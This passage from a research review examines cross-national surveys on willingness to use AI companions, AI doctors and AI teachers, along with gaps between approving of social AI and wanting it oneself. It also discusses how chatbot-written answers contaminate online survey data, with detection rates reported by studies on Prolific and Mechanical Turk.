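The largest international comparison comes from the Global Digital Wellbeing Survey, which a Saudi cultural centre ran online in July and August 2023 with 35,018 internet users in 35 countries. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from the 30,994 people who completed at least half of the survey. The paper counted people as willing to give AI a role if they somewhat or strongly agreed that they would use it in that role.

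| Role for AI | Average across countries | Lowest and highest country | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 75.7% | 50.8% to 89.2% | 4.3 points |
| Mental health adviser | 60.6% | 33.0% to 85.9% | 7.7 points |
| Teacher of one's child | 49.8% | 24.9% to 77.4% | 13.7 points |
| Doctor | 45.3% | 25.6% to 71.3% | 14.5 points |

Men were more willing than women in every role. Willingness was generally high in countries such as Egypt and low in countries such as France. After the researchers adjusted for gender, trust in online information, loneliness and other personal traits, countries still differed by nearly 30 points.

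Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that vague wording may have inflated the figure for companions. The survey asked whether people would use an AI companion for help with "day-to-day tasks", which could describe a calendar assistant. The wording may also explain why lonelier people were hardly any more willing than others to have an AI companion (the predicted difference was 0.2 points).

In a second analysis of the same survey, published in *Telematics and Informatics*, Magnus Liebherr and colleagues looked at psychological needs. In *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion*, Dolan (2026) reports that people who felt capable in their own lives were more open to an AI doctor or teacher, while people who felt in control of their decisions were more open to an AI companion or mental health adviser. Feeling connected to others made little difference overall.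 The researchers grouped the countries into nine cultural regions and found that 62.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa would use an AI companion, compared with 32.9% in the Nordic countries.

The two analyses contradict each other. In the first, at least 50.8% of respondents in every country were in favour of a companion, so no region could have had the 32.9% reported in the second. The researchers must have counted or weighted the answers differently. Northern Europe ranks towards the bottom and Arab countries towards the top in both analyses, so the order of the regions is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

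Some of the differences may also come from how people use rating scales. Liebherr and colleagues told Dolan that they couldn't formally establish that the questions measured the same thing in every culture. *CompanionSim* gives a reason to take this seriously, because in its four-country experiment, people in Nigeria rated chatbots higher than people elsewhere did, whether or not the chatbot behaved like a companion. People in all four countries reacted to companion-like behavior in much the same way. A researcher who compared only the ratings of companion-like chatbots might have concluded that Nigerians are especially fond of AI companions.

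The 35-country survey may also exaggerate willingness, especially in countries where fewer people are online, because online samples tend to include too many urban, educated people. Its answers may be out of date too, since they were collected in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which surveyed people twice about letting AI make decisions, found less acceptance the second time.

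Someone in Cairo may happily use an AI companion and still worry about what it does with her data, so willingness doesn't show a lack of concern, either. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) did ask about fears in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, surveying 500 people in each country about AI in jobs such as doctor and care worker. They warn against designing AI for everyone around Western values. Most of the open answers and interviews about social AI come from the United States or China, so they are a poor guide to what people in Lagos or Jakarta would say.

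### Do people worry for themselves or for others?

Mathur and colleagues asked participants how glad they were that a service existed for others and how willing they were to seek it out themselves. The first rating was higher in all 12 scenarios. This support-adoption gap averaged 0.20, or 0.8 of a point on the original five-point scale. It was smallest (0.14) for a chatbot that reports an elderly parent's fall and largest (0.23) for robots that suggest a break from work.

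People may approve of social AI for others but not want it themselves because they don't need it. A participant without an elderly parent, for example, has no reason to seek out a fall alarm. Approving of a service also takes less enthusiasm than wanting to use it, since someone can be glad that a hospital has a chapel and never go in. The study had no ordinary service for comparison, so a similar gap between approval and personal interest might appear for chapels or hearing aids. The data therefore don't show that people think social AI is good enough for others but too risky for themselves.

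A third rating, whether participants would actively avoid each service, is a better measure of fear. The average was below the midpoint in every scenario, from 0.27 for the fall-alert chatbot to 0.48 for a remotely controlled robot that suggests breaks. This suggests that much of the gap reflects a lack of interest or need, although the averages could be this low even if a minority strongly objected.

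The gap was smaller among people who felt they understood AI. In the quarter of participants who rated their AI knowledge lowest, the average was 0.45 for seeking out the services and 0.69 for being glad they existed, a gap of 0.24. In the highest quarter, the averages were 0.72 and 0.89, a gap of 0.17. Confident users may know better what these systems can do, or people who like AI may learn more about it. If the sample contains too many regular users, the wider public is probably less willing to use social AI than these 200 people.

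When people describe harm, they often seem to have others in mind. Pew asked about "people who use" chatbots for loneliness, and 39% of adults said these people are hurt more than helped. Four months earlier, only 10% of adults had told Pew that they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Even if all of them were among the 39%, about three-quarters of that group would not use chatbots this way. Some may stay away because they fear for themselves, so the figure doesn't prove that they worry only about others.

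People say they are glad social AI exists for others, but also that it hurts those others. These views do not necessarily conflict. The two surveys asked different people, and a fall alarm is a different product from a chatbot for lonely people. A person can also think a companion is bad for its users and still believe adults should be free to choose one. To separate these views, researchers would have to ask the same people whether the same product would harm them, whether it would harm others, and whether companies should be allowed to offer it.

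### Answers written by AI

The discussion so far assumes that participants wrote their own answers. But someone who takes online surveys for money can paste a question into a chatbot and submit its answer. In a survey about social AI, researchers might then count concerns generated by a chatbot as those of participants.

Estimates of how often participants use language models to answer open questions depend on what researchers count. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero report that 34% of participants said they had done so, in a sample of around 800 Prolific users according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. That figure includes anyone who had ever used a model this way, even if only to polish their wording. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in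 which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but some will have had innocent reasons.

Studies that looked for stronger evidence of chatbot use found lower rates. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keys that 928 Prolific participants pressed in mid-2025 with the text they submitted. About 9% submitted answers they apparently hadn't typed.

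For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy in the same summer. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. The share of suspected participants differed greatly between recruitment sites. It was 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older site for paid online tasks.

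Fully automated respondents seem to be rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. On Mechanical Turk, the share was about 16%. Prolific funded the study and made the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has built an AI agent that can complete surveys, objected that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't given them the tool. Jonathan Robinson of CloudResearch, which also recruits survey participants, writes in *The Bots Have Arrived* that his company has now caught fully autonomous agents trying to take its surveys.

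People can spot many AI-written answers, but not all. Two raters in Xu and Malkin's study accepted 11 participants whom the copying and pasting rules had flagged, and suspected six whom the rules had not flagged. Nobody knew for certain who had used AI, so the raters may have been right in some of these cases. Odd questions helped to identify AI use. When the survey asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, such as Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants did, and the rest were more likely to choose a dead relative or Taylor Swift.

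Mathur and colleagues told participants not to use ChatGPT or other writing assistants, switched on Prolific's automatic detector and read every answer themselves. The instruction may have helped, since Xu and Malkin asked a group of 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI and suspected none of them of using it. But with a group that small, the true rate of AI use could be as high as about 6%. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* states that when the detector flags an answer as AI-generated, it is correct 98.7% of the time, but this figure doesn't show how many AI-written answers the detector misses.

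Even a few chatbot-written answers could distort a list of concerns, because they tend to cover more themes. In the drone survey, suspected AI answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the rest. If chatbots wrote 12 of the 200 answers about social AI (6%) and each answer listed four concerns, those answers would supply 48 of the 231 codes. If all 12 mentioned data privacy, they would make up more than a third of its 33 mentions.

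AI-written answers would raise some concerns more than others. In the drone survey, 29.6% of the human answers asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 11.1% of the suspected AI ones. Chatbots' answers were also more alike than people's. They would probably make familiar worries look more common and unusual ones rarer, and they would reduce the number of people who say they have no concerns.

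Stopping people from pasting text does not fully prevent them from using AI to answer. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data. The researchers recommend recording keystrokes and asking people directly about AI use. Some people will still read a chatbot's list of worries, agree with all of them and type them in. Their agreement may be sincere, but their answers don't show which worries they would have raised on their own.
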